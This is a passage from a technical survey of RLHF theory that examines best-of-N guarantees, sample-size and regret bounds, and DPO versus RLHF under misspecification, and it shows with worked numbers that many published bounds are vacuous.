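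Nobody can measure ε or C for human preferences, but human choices give an upper bound on the pairwise error ε_pw. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when r̂ ranks a pair wrongly, a person's choice contradicts it at least half the time, so ε_pw is at most twice the rate at which r̂ disagrees with individual human choices on random pairs from the reference model. This bound is loose, since a disagreement rate of 29% would show only that ε_pw is at most 58%. Establishing an error of one in 1,000 would require collecting enough votes on each pair to settle which response is better, and then finding no mistakes in about 3,000 pairs.

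*Best-of-Tails* tries to avoid the unknown quantities by setting the degree of caution separately for each prompt, using only the candidates' proxy scores. It estimates how densely the scores cluster near the maximum. If high scores are rare, it behaves more like best-of-N, and if they are common, more like the chi-squared rule. The paper reports that this outperforms fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

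However, one cannot tell from proxy scores whether the proxy is right. The same scores are compatible with a true reward that agrees with all of them and with one that is zero for the top response, and the best N differs between the two. *Best-of-Tails* criticises earlier work for relying on C, but its own theory still contains ε and C. Its general bound can be vacuous even for a perfect reward model. For such a model, the bound is at least 5.2 when C = 100, samples are unlimited and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

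The direct approach is to try several values of N on held-out prompts and have people compare the results with the reference model's responses. This doesn't require C or any measure of reward error, and it estimates something close to what Sriraman and Block's theorem bounds. But telling a 62% win rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence takes about 4,800 comparisons at each value of N.

The result is also a single N for all prompts, while the theorems use a separate N for each prompt. Ten candidates almost always include a good response when half of the reference model's responses are good, but they include none about 90% of the time when only 1% are good.

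## Sample-size bounds for learning from a fixed set of preferences

The guarantees for best-of-N contain a reward error ε that nobody can measure for human preferences. Other theorems bound the error in terms of the number of comparisons in a fixed dataset. The algorithm has no access to r*, but the proofs assume that r* has a known form, usually a weighted sum of features that the developer already has.

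### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the result that much later work builds on. Remove the last layer of a language model, and what remains turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers, the features φ(x, y). The theorem assumes that

r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y)

for some unknown weights θ* of bounded length. This is a strong form of realizability, because the features must already contain everything that people care about, leaving only d weights to find. In InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, the features could also change during reward training. Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to simplify the analysis.

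Under the Bradley-Terry model, finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable is logistic regression on feature differences. With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) / γ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R))

Error here means the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the n compared pairs. C is an unspecified constant, and R is the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow. (The printed lemma has R/2 in place of R, but its proof requires R.) If the comparisons do not cover every direction in feature space, the bound has an extra term.

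For d = 4,096, a common width for a model with about 7 billion parameters, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.20. If reward differences can reach 5, γ is about 0.0066 and the bound is about 30 with C set to 1. The error is already limited to 10, because the true and predicted differences both lie between −5 and 5.

| Largest reward difference R | Strongest preference | γ | Bound on the error | Largest possible error |
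|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 4,460 | 20 |

Bringing the bound down to 1 at R = 5 would take about 93 million comparisons.

### The flat tail of the logistic function

The constant γ is the slope of the logistic function at R, where the curve is flattest. Increasing a reward difference from 0 to 1 raises the preference probability by 23 percentage points, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises it by only 1.1. Labels provide information about preference probabilities, so recovering rewards requires converting those probabilities into reward differences. Underestimating a probability by one percentage point lowers the inferred difference by 0.04 if the true difference is 0, and by about 0.9 if it is 5.

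In the proof, γ is the least curvature that any compared pair can contribute to the training loss. Weights that mispredict reward differences by e therefore increase the loss by at least about γ · e². Label noise can offset this increase by at most about e · √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The fitted weights have the lowest loss, so the increase cannot exceed the offset, and dividing both by γ · e gives the bound.

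In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify the same exponential factor in bounds for data collected during training. They point out that large reward differences are common in practice. If a question has one correct answer, almost everyone prefers it to a wrong one, which implies a large R under the Bradley-Terry model.

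The bound overstates the method's error for two reasons. It applies the slope at R to every pair, even though most pairs may be close in reward. It also treats the label noise as equally large everywhere, although labels are nearly deterministic when one response is far better. The standard large-sample formula for logistic regression accounts for both. Even if every pair had a reward difference of 5, that formula would give an error of √(d/(nγ)), about 2.5 instead of 30. But it isn't reliable here either, because the model has 4,096 weights to fit and only about 670 of the 100,000 labels would favour the worse response.

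The size of such a bound can be a poor guide to a method's accuracy. For example, when people rank K responses, a developer can fit the whole ranking or split it into pairs, as InstructGPT did. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking is more accurate with enough data. Yet for K = 4 and R = 5, their error bound for fitting the whole ranking is over 2,000 times larger than the one for splitting. They attribute the gap to a loose analysis.

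Bounds in recent papers still include the worst-case slope. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies Zhu and colleagues' lemma to two rewards at once. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares whole sequences of H steps, with total rewards between 0 and H. Its constants include the slope at H, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at unit scale and H = 100.

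### From reward weights to a policy

The highest-scoring response can be a bad one even when the average error on the compared pairs is small. Suppose a response whose features no other response shares appears in a single comparison, against a response that is better by 1. If it wins, which happens with probability 27%, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the constraints permit. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the top score loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is.

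Their remedy is pessimism. The algorithm keeps every weight vector whose distance from the fitted one is within the error bound, works out the worst expected reward each policy could have under any of them, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. With probability 1 − δ this set contains θ*, so the worst-case score never overrates a policy. In the three-way split of the gap, only the comparator's underrating can then cause a loss. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

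J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) / γ · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the comparator's responses, and Σ is the average outer product of each feature difference in the data with itself. The last factor measures coverage and is large if φ* − v points in a direction in which few of the compared responses differ. The fixed vector v sets the zero point of the reward, and Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

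Over the training pairs, the root-mean-square size of the coverage factor is exactly √d, or 64 here. For a single prompt on which φ* − v resembles a typical training pair, the bound is about 1,950 (roughly 30 × 64), even though the gap cannot exceed 5. The factor can be much smaller over many prompts, because it is computed from the features averaged across them.

With these numbers, the algorithm would also learn nothing from the preferences. The largest possible error is 10, so with an error limit of 30 the set would contain every weight vector the assumptions allow. The policy with the best worst case would then be the one whose average features lie closest to v. To make use of the preferences, a developer would have to tune a much smaller limit by trial and error, and the guarantee would no longer be proven to hold with the stated probability.

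Zhu and colleagues describe pessimistic maximum likelihood as optimal up to constant factors. Their lower bound for any method has the same dependence on √(d/n) and coverage but does not contain γ, so those constant factors include one of 150 at R = 5. They also acknowledge that the algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and suggest replacing it with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their 2024 paper on KL regularisation, Huang, Zhan and colleagues found that penalty too weak for this purpose.

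### RLHF and DPO with an exact optimiser

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of analysis to compare RLHF with DPO. It assumes that the reward is linear in d_R features and that the policy is loglinear, meaning that the logarithm of each response's probability is linear in d_P features, up to a normalising constant. It also assumes an oracle that finds the exact minimum of each training loss and, for RLHF, the exact best policy for the learned reward. The oracle removes computational error but does not reveal r*. Knowledge of r* enters through the realizability assumption that the true reward is linear in the given features and the best regularised policy is loglinear.

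Leaving out logarithms and curvature constants, the bounds on the gap in expected true reward are

RLHF: β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + Λ_R · √(d_R/n)

DPO: β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + Λ_P · d_P/(βn)

The KL term made the Transfer Q* bound vacuous in the 200-token example, but Nika and colleagues omit it when they compare the methods. They also omit the coverage numbers Λ_R and Λ_P, which are large when some direction in feature space has little data. These numbers add a further, implicit dependence on the feature dimension d. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the data's total squared variation across all d directions is at most 4. At least one direction therefore has squared variation of at most 4/d, which makes Λ at least √d/2, or 32 for d = 4,096. With n = 100,000 and β = 0.1, the statistical terms are then at least 6.5 for RLHF and 13 for DPO, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

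Under the paper's Bradley-Terry model, that scale also limits the theorem to cases where no response is preferred to another more than 73% of the time.

From the two formulas, Nika and colleagues infer that RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot. If d_R = d_P = d, and ignoring Λ_R and Λ_P, the crossover is at n = d/β², about 410,000 comparisons in this example. This inference fails when both methods use the same features. Substituting the reward that DPO implies for a loglinear policy turns the DPO loss into the RLHF reward loss, so the two methods fit the same reward and, with an exact optimiser, return the same policy (unless the limits on the weights interfere). The rates differ because the RLHF proof does not use the fact that a policy's shortfall on the regularised objective is β times a KL divergence, which shrinks with the square of the reward error.

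What survives is the comparison of dimensions. If r* depends on fewer features than the policy needs, RLHF has less to learn.

Nika and colleagues also replace the oracle with gradient methods. Their convergence rate for reward learning is (1 − 1/n)^t after t steps. With n = 100,000 comparisons, reducing the remaining squared error by a factor of 100 takes about 460,000 passes over the data. For DPO the rate is (1 − β/n)^t, and the same reduction takes about 4.6 million passes at β = 0.1.

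A different success measure gives far faster rates. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) measures only the regret from always choosing the top-scoring response. This regret is zero once the learned reward ranks the best response first. For a fixed model class, the paper proves that expected regret falls exponentially with n. The result again relies on an oracle that minimises the training loss exactly.

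### When the true reward does not fit the policy class

The claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk for a general audience, Gopalan describes this as a model in which you can "wiggle" each output probability independently. Real models share their weights across all prompts and responses, so they can express only some of the possible reward functions β · log(π/π_ref).

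*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those its policy can express, with closeness depending on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The paper's example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the response with reward 2 therefore always lowers the probability of the response with reward 1.

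If training starts from θ = 0 and almost all comparisons are between the middling response and the worst, DPO learns correctly that the middling response is better by 1. The only way to represent this is to raise θ, which makes the best response less likely. The table gives the results for β = 1 and unlimited data.

| Training | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
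| None | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons middling against worst | 1.0 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 67% | 1.42 |

DPO can make a policy worse than it was before training, even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the optimiser is perfect, and the starting policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third. More data or better coverage by the reference model therefore cannot repair a failure of realizability.

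The last row also depends on an oracle. Gopalan and colleagues say that RLHF would have raised expected reward for any policy class if its first stage had learned r* accurately. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that RLHF can also favour the response that people like less. However, this results from the trade-off in its objective, and a developer can respond by lowering β or improving the reward model.

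Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of every training response. The method allows only numbers that would not change the RLHF solution if added to the reward, at least for policies near the reference model. These numbers account for the part of r* that the policy cannot represent. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution requires a large β. In one test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. On the biology questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 52.4%.

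### Which method wins

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the combinations, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It measures success by the regularised objective under r*, which avoids the leftover KL term.

| True reward fits the reward class | Best policy fits the policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
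| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy, RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards, otherwise either may win |

In the first two rows, RLHF benefits from an assumption that amounts to having r*, because with unlimited data and a reward class that contains r*, the first stage recovers r* up to a constant. A developer who doesn't have r* cannot tell which row applies.

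The sizes of actual models suggest that the third row applies. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had only 6 billion. Shi and colleagues argue for the second row instead, because a policy has a harder function to represent than a reward model, which only has to score the finished text. To choose the first token well, a policy must account for everything the reference model might write afterwards, as the soft value does in controlled decoding.

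One example is a two-token task in which only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity to get its error down to about √(k · log d/n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and n = 10,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.09 and 0.41. At a million comparisons they are 0.009 and 0.004, so they no longer show an advantage for the reward model. An estimator that takes longer to compute keeps the advantage at every n. The proof also gives both methods the correct weights for the second token, which is a small oracle assumption.

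In experiments with GPT-2 Large, a learned reward model was more accurate than DPO's implied reward on small datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Another reward model was used as the true reward r*.

Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the third row by a different argument. If the best linear reward differs from r* by up to ε_app, RLHF has an additional loss of up to 2ε_app that more data cannot remove. They say that DPO can avoid this by reducing β as n grows, provided that the KL divergence between the best loglinear policy and the regularised optimum stays bounded, but it generally does not. By the identity in the first section, β times that divergence equals the loglinear policy's loss on the regularised objective. As β goes to zero, this loss approaches the policy's shortfall in unregularised expected reward, which is positive because weights of bounded length give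 every response some probability, including the bad ones. DPO's additional loss therefore cannot be reduced to zero either, unless the policy class grows as β shrinks.

### Bounds without the optimal parameters

For nonlinear rewards, the theorem by Zhu and colleagues has a term that does not vanish as n grows, and its measure of coverage depends on the reward's gradients at the unknown θ*. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to both in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that existing bounds depend on "unattainable optimal parameters", on the complexity of the reward class, or on constants that remain even with infinite data, and that nobody can compute such bounds.

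They make two changes. A finer analysis of the label noise shows that the stubborn term can shrink with n. They then expand the loss around the learned parameters θ̂ instead of θ*, so that coverage depends on gradients a computer can evaluate. The key quantity is α̂, the smallest eigenvalue of the average squared gradient difference over the compared pairs. It measures how much the data reveal about the parameter direction they cover worst. For linear rewards with no regulariser, the new bound is

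error ≤ b₁ · √(8d · log(2d/δ)/n) / (ζ · √α̂)

where b₁ limits the length of the gradient and ζ is the smallest slope of the logistic function, the same quantity as γ.

A developer who accepts the assumptions can calculate this bound. However, b₁/√α̂ is at least √d/2, for the same reason as Λ was. With d = 4,096, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and R = 5, the bound is at least 9,500, compared with 30 for Zhu and colleagues' bound. The largest possible error is 10. The improvement for linear rewards is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the older bound also vanishes if its regulariser is zero or shrinks as n grows.

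The bounds still require the true parameters to lie in the class and the eigenvalue α̂ to be positive. α̂ cannot be positive with fewer comparisons than parameters, so a reward model with a billion trainable parameters would need at least a billion comparisons. For nonlinear rewards, n must also exceed an unspecified threshold n*, and the network must have bounded and smoothly varying second derivatives, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation.

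The most restrictive condition limits B, the radius of the region that contains the parameters. If b₁ bounds the gradient's length and b₂ bounds the second derivatives, the condition implies that B · b₂ is less than b₁/(4d), where d is the number of parameters. Between the centre of the region and its edge, the gradient therefore changes by less than 1/(4d) of its maximum permitted length, which is 0.3% for 84 parameters and 0.006% for 4,096. A function whose gradient changes this little is practically linear, so the theorem extends only slightly beyond the linear case it was meant to generalise.

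The analysis may be more useful for choosing what to compare. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot, where the simulator supplies the true reward. After 100 comparisons, the model predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Another 50 chosen at random raised this to 77.4%, while 50 chosen to increase α̂ raised it to 96.4%. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any meaningful bound is possible when the true parameters lie outside the class.

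### Stability under feature coverage

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* criticises analyses in the style of Zhu and colleagues for requiring too much coverage and for treating policy training as an exact calculation. It instead studies algorithmic stability, which is how much the trained policy would change if one training prompt were different. If the policy would change very little, its performance on the training prompts is a good guide to its performance on new ones.

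This approach depends on the paper's assumption that ground-truth rewards are available for all prompts and responses, so n counts prompts and the theorems contain no preference labels. The paper also assumes that r* is linear in known features and that the policy is the reference model reweighted by the same features. The best policy then has the same weights as the reward, θ*. The paper proves that training on a finite dataset with enough varied prompts recovers θ* exactly, which could not happen with noisy human choices.

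For less varied prompts, the paper instead assumes a feature-coverage condition. Each feature vector must lie in the directions the training prompts explore, up to a remainder no larger than about 1/n. The gap on the regularised objective is then at most of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. The paper calls this bound dimension-free because d does not appear in it, but the bound still depends on dimension through a constant, Γ₁, which contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. If features of bounded length vary in k directions, that eigenvalue is at most a constant divided by k. Γ₁ therefore grows at least in proportion to k, and the bound at least in proportion to √(k/n).

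The paper also covers gradient training, but its guarantees require far more steps than are used in practice. To match the accuracy of the exact solution with n prompts, full gradient ascent needs n² steps and stochastic gradient ascent needs n⁴. For 100,000 prompts, that means 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ steps.

According to the paper's impact statement, bounds based on linear rewards may miss the risks of complex, nonlinear human preferences, and applying these bounds in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

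## Regret bounds for collecting preferences during training

A fixed dataset may lack the comparisons that matter most. Online RLHF collects comparisons as the model learns. In each round, the model receives a prompt and writes two responses, a person chooses between them, and the developer refits the reward and updates the policy. If the policy starts to favour a bad response, it will write that response more often, and people can reject it.

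Theorems for this setting usually bound the regret added up over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_t)]

Here J_β(π) is the expected true reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), π*_β is the policy that maximises J_β, and π_t is the policy used in round t. Most papers on the subject write η for 1/β, so β = 0.1 becomes η = 10.

### From √T to log T

After t comparisons, the error in a well-specified reward model is typically proportional to 1/√t. If each round's loss is proportional to that error, total regret over T rounds grows like √T. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves such a bound for linear rewards and Bradley-Terry comparisons. The bound also subtracts a KL term, which can be dropped without changing the √T rate.

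The KL penalty allows a faster rate. The loss on the regularised objective is at most η times the mean squared error in the reward, averaged over the responses of a policy between the learned one and the ideal one. Squared errors shrink like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t grows only like log T. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/t is about 10, compared with about 198 for the sum of 1/√t.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic bound for this setting that needs no coverage assumption. After each response, their learner observes r*(x, y) plus independent noise. This is weaker than knowing r* exactly, but averaging enough observations would reveal r*. They justify the assumption by citing reasoning models, whose training uses a correct-or-incorrect signal. For helpfulness, a developer would have to supply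 r̂ instead, and the theorem would then bound regret measured by r̂.

The logarithmic rate also appears only once T is large enough. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study K responses with unrelated rewards, again observed directly with noise. They prove that regret grows at most like ηK(log T)² if η is below √(T/K), and at most like √(KT) otherwise, with nearly matching lower bounds. The threshold makes sense because the loss is quadratic only for reward errors smaller than about β. After T/K tries per response, the error is about √(K/T), which falls below β when T exceeds η²K. At η = 10, that takes 100 tries per response, which is impossible if every possible text counts as a separate response. A bound for language models therefore has to assume that rewards for different responses are related.

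Three other papers get fast rates from comparisons alone: *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) and Enoch Kang's *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*.

| Source | Growth of regret | Learner observes | Comparator | Preference model |
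|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Preference Learning* | √T | Comparisons | Regularised optimum | Bradley-Terry, linear reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | log T | r* plus noise | Regularised optimum | None needed |
| Ji and colleagues | (log T)², or √T if η is large | r* plus noise | Regularised optimum | None needed |
| Wu and colleagues | log T | Comparisons | Regularised optimum or equilibrium | Bradley-Terry or general |
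| Lee and colleagues | (log T)² or √T, whichever bound is smaller | Comparisons | Regularised equilibrium | Bilinear in known features |
| Kang | Constant | Comparisons | Best response, no penalty | Bradley-Terry |

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues point out that earlier tight bounds either assume direct reward observations or hold only for the Bradley-Terry model. They instead use a general preference model, P*(x, y₁, y₂), which gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. These preferences need not come from an underlying reward and may even be cyclic.

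Without a reward, "optimal" needs a new definition. Wu and colleagues define a game in which two policies compete for people's votes, each with a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. Their comparator is the Nash equilibrium, the policy that no opponent can beat after both penalties are applied. A policy's loss in one round is ½ minus its lowest score against any opponent. The theorem thus guarantees a policy that is hard to beat in comparisons, without reference to r*.

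The algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and records which the person prefers. It then estimates P* by maximum likelihood from all comparisons so far and adopts the equilibrium policy for that estimate. Under Bradley-Terry, it estimates a reward and adopts the policy that maximises the regularised objective. The algorithm is called "greedy" because it uses its current estimate without adjustment. Earlier methods were optimistic, adding a bonus to the estimated reward of responses they had rarely tried. Computing that bonus is often impractical for large models.

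With probability at least 1 − δ, Wu and colleagues prove,

Regret(T) = O(exp(η) · d · log(N · T/δ))

N is the number of candidate preference models. The eluder dimension d measures how often a new comparison can still surprise the learner, in the sense that two candidates that agreed on all the earlier data disagree about this one. (It can itself grow with log T.)

The theorem replaces direct access to r* with other assumptions. P* must be one of the N candidates (realizability again), and the algorithm must find the exact best fit and the exact equilibrium. The equilibrium has no closed form, so in their experiments Wu and colleagues found it by repeatedly applying a fixed-point formula over six possible responses, which would be infeasible over every possible text.

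Greedy sampling works because the KL penalty keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. Every candidate can therefore produce any response that the reference model can, so the algorithm explores without an exploration bonus. The proof also uses these bounds on the probabilities to bound the error on one policy's responses in terms of the error on another's, for which there is data.

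The regret counts only the response from the current policy. The person giving feedback also reads one from the reference model, which never improves.

### Constants that grow exponentially

Two candidate policies' probabilities for the same response can differ by a factor of e^(2η), so each conversion from one policy's responses to another's multiplies the bound. This factor appears in the Bradley-Terry proof. The theorem in the main text has exp(η), but the appendix proof ends with 4η · exp(2η + 1). Wu and colleagues explain that the main theorems concern only how regret scales with T.

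| β | η | exp(η) | exp(2η) | Constant in the Bradley-Terry proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 148 | 22,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

(The last column should be about five times larger, because the proof uses the slope of the logistic function where it needs the square of the slope.)

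Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, d is 1, δ is 0.05 and η is 10. Every candidate policy scores between −1 and 1 on the regularised objective, so regret over T rounds cannot exceed 2T. The printed bound grows only logarithmically, but it stays above 2T, and is therefore vacuous, until T reaches about 800 billion comparisons.

The exponential factor depends on the range of the reward divided by β. The figures above are for rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards can differ by as much as 5, exp(2η) becomes exp(10η), or about 3 × 10⁴³ at η = 10.

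The proof for general preferences has a term with η³ · exp(9η), which makes its constant about 2 × 10⁴³ even for the smaller range. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) reduces the dependence to η · exp(3η) for the same algorithm and removes the eluder dimension, but adds another factor of log T. At η = 10, η · exp(3η) is still about 10¹⁴. The paper also has a bound that keeps the eluder dimension and reduces the dependence to η · exp(η), or about 220,000. It finds that optimistic exploration has the better guarantee for large η.

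Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations cannot settle this because they use only η = 1, 2 and 3. At η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between the bounds.

The flat tail of the logistic function, described in the previous section, causes a separate exponential dependence on the size of the reward. Researchers had conjectured that online methods could not avoid it. In their paper on exp(R_max) scaling, Chen and colleagues disproved this with an algorithm called SE-POPO, whose bound has no such dependence.

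Lee and colleagues avoid a factor exponential in η by assuming that the available responses cover every direction in feature space. They also show that the fast rate doesn't depend on the KL divergence, because any strongly convex penalty makes the loss quadratic in the error. But their bounds grow quickly with the number of features d. The √T bound scales with d², so with d = 4,096 and every other factor set to 1, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 3 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

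### Zero regret with poor responses

A learner with small regularised regret can still give responses that are far from the best under r*, because the comparator itself may give poor ones. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1, all others have 0, and η is 10. If the reference model gives the good response with probability one in 1,000, the regularised optimum gives it 96% of the time. If that probability is one in a million, the optimum gives it only 2% of the time. A learner that matched this second optimum from the first round would have zero regularised regret and an expected true reward of 0.02.

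In general, if π* is the best policy without a penalty,

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + (regularised loss in round t)

Learning shrinks only the second term. The first term remains from the Transfer Q* bound and adds T times its value over T rounds. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not achieve the best ordinary regret.

A smaller β reduces the leftover but increases η. If a response has probability p under the reference model, the regularised optimum can give it at least half the time only when η is about log(1/p) or more. The factor exp(2η) is then at least about 1/p², which is 10¹² for a one-in-a-million response and about 10⁸⁷ for the 200-token response in the section on Transfer Q*. The bound on the ratio between policies makes greedy sampling safe, but it also limits how far greedy sampling can improve on the reference model.

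### Constant regret and the unregularised benchmark

Kang trains with the penalty but leaves it out of the regret. Both responses in each round come from the current policy. As in his result for fixed datasets, the regret counts only the true reward lost by always giving the response that r̂ ranks highest, so it can be zero even when the policy gives the best response only half the time. Kang proves that the expected total regret stays below a constant, however large T is.

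The two theorems measure different things, so this result is not a faster version of the logarithmic one. Kang's regret excludes the responses that people read during training. Kang's theorem also assumes an exact search for the top-scoring response among everything the reference model might write, which best-of-N only approximates.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry feedback, an exact fit and a compact class of continuous reward functions that contains the true reward. It also assumes that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, one response scores higher than all others by at least a fixed margin.

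Compactness and the margin leave only finitely many rules for choosing the top response, so the expected loss is either zero or at least some fixed amount. Because the true reward is in the class, it predicts comparisons better than any reward that leads to a wrong rule. The chance that such a reward still fits best falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of these chances is finite. If the true reward were outside the class, the best-fitting reward could lead to wrong responses indefinitely, and regret would grow in proportion to T.

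The margin condition is severe because it requires the best response to have a clearly higher reward than even a copy of itself with one comma changed. Kang argues that people may not notice very small differences in reward, but that is a reason to expect near-ties, which the condition rules out.

The condition also conflicts with the usual reward models. Kang proves that two rewards in the class choose the same responses if they differ by less than half the margin. In a class of linear models or neural networks whose weights can vary continuously within a box, steps smaller than this connect any two rewards, so no step can change the chosen response. All rewards in the class must therefore agree on the best response to almost every prompt, leaving nothing to learn about it. The theorem is nontrivial only for classes that split into separate pieces.

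The constant contains another exponential. If centred rewards lie between −B and B, a policy can reduce a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(2ηB), which is about 5 × 10⁸ for η = 10 and B = 1. A comparison involves two responses, which squares the factor, and the proof squares it again, giving exp(8ηB), or about 6 × 10³⁴. Even with the remaining factors at their most favourable, the bound on total regret exceeds 10³⁷ times the largest possible loss in one round. A second theorem covers general preferences with finitely many candidates and has a factor of only exp(2η). With two candidates and η = 10, its bound is still 500 million times the largest possible loss in one round.

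In Kang's simulation, with six responses and η between 1 and 3, total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. He tried 46 random problems before finding one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on each of 20,000 prompts. He acknowledges that even this problem satisfies the margin only for the true reward, because the fitted class includes a reward that scores every response equally.

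### What the feedback has to be like

These proofs for comparisons all assume that each label is drawn independently from a fixed preference probability for that prompt and pair. In practice, raters change, and their standards change as the model improves. An algorithm that gives all past comparisons equal weight keeps learning from choices people would no longer make. The noise also isn't independent when one person labels hundreds of pairs, because that person's habits affect all of them, so the squared error may not shrink like 1/t.

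Raters' choices may also consistently reflect a reward other than r*. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equally often. The better one has a true reward of 0.5 and the longer one 0.4, but raters choose as if length added 0.2. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the longer reply 27% of the time, but the learned policy settles at 73%. The regret theorem can still hold for the reward implied by the raters' choices, but regularised regret measured with r* grows by about 0.046 per round, reaching about 460 after 10,000 rounds.

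## How a reward model with low error can still give a bad policy

A reward model can be right about nearly all its data and still produce a bad policy, because training can lead the policy to favour responses that the data barely cover. Several researchers have analysed this failure by using the true reward r* in their proofs but giving the algorithm only the learned reward r̂.

### Safe and unsafe training data

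Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask which training data rule the failure out. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses on which developers train the reward model. The error of r̂ is

ε = E_D[|r̂ − r*|] / (range of r*)

This is a mean absolute error, whereas earlier sections used the root-mean-square error. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given ε and a regret limit L, D counts as safe if, for every reward model r̂ with an error of at most ε, a policy that is exactly optimal for r̂ has regret below L.

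Any D that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt and rewards from 0 to 1, the argument is short. Suppose a is the best response but the policy picks b. Then r̂ scores b at least as high as a, so its errors on the two responses must add up to at least r*(a) − r*(b). Each error counts towards ε in proportion to the response's probability under D, which gives

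regret ≤ ε / (probability of the rarest response under D)

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar bound for decisions over many steps and show that it is tight up to a factor of √2. For language models, the denominator is too small for the bound to be useful. If D gives some response a probability of e^(−100), like the 200-token response in the section on Transfer Q*, the bound guarantees regret below 0.1 only if ε is below 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

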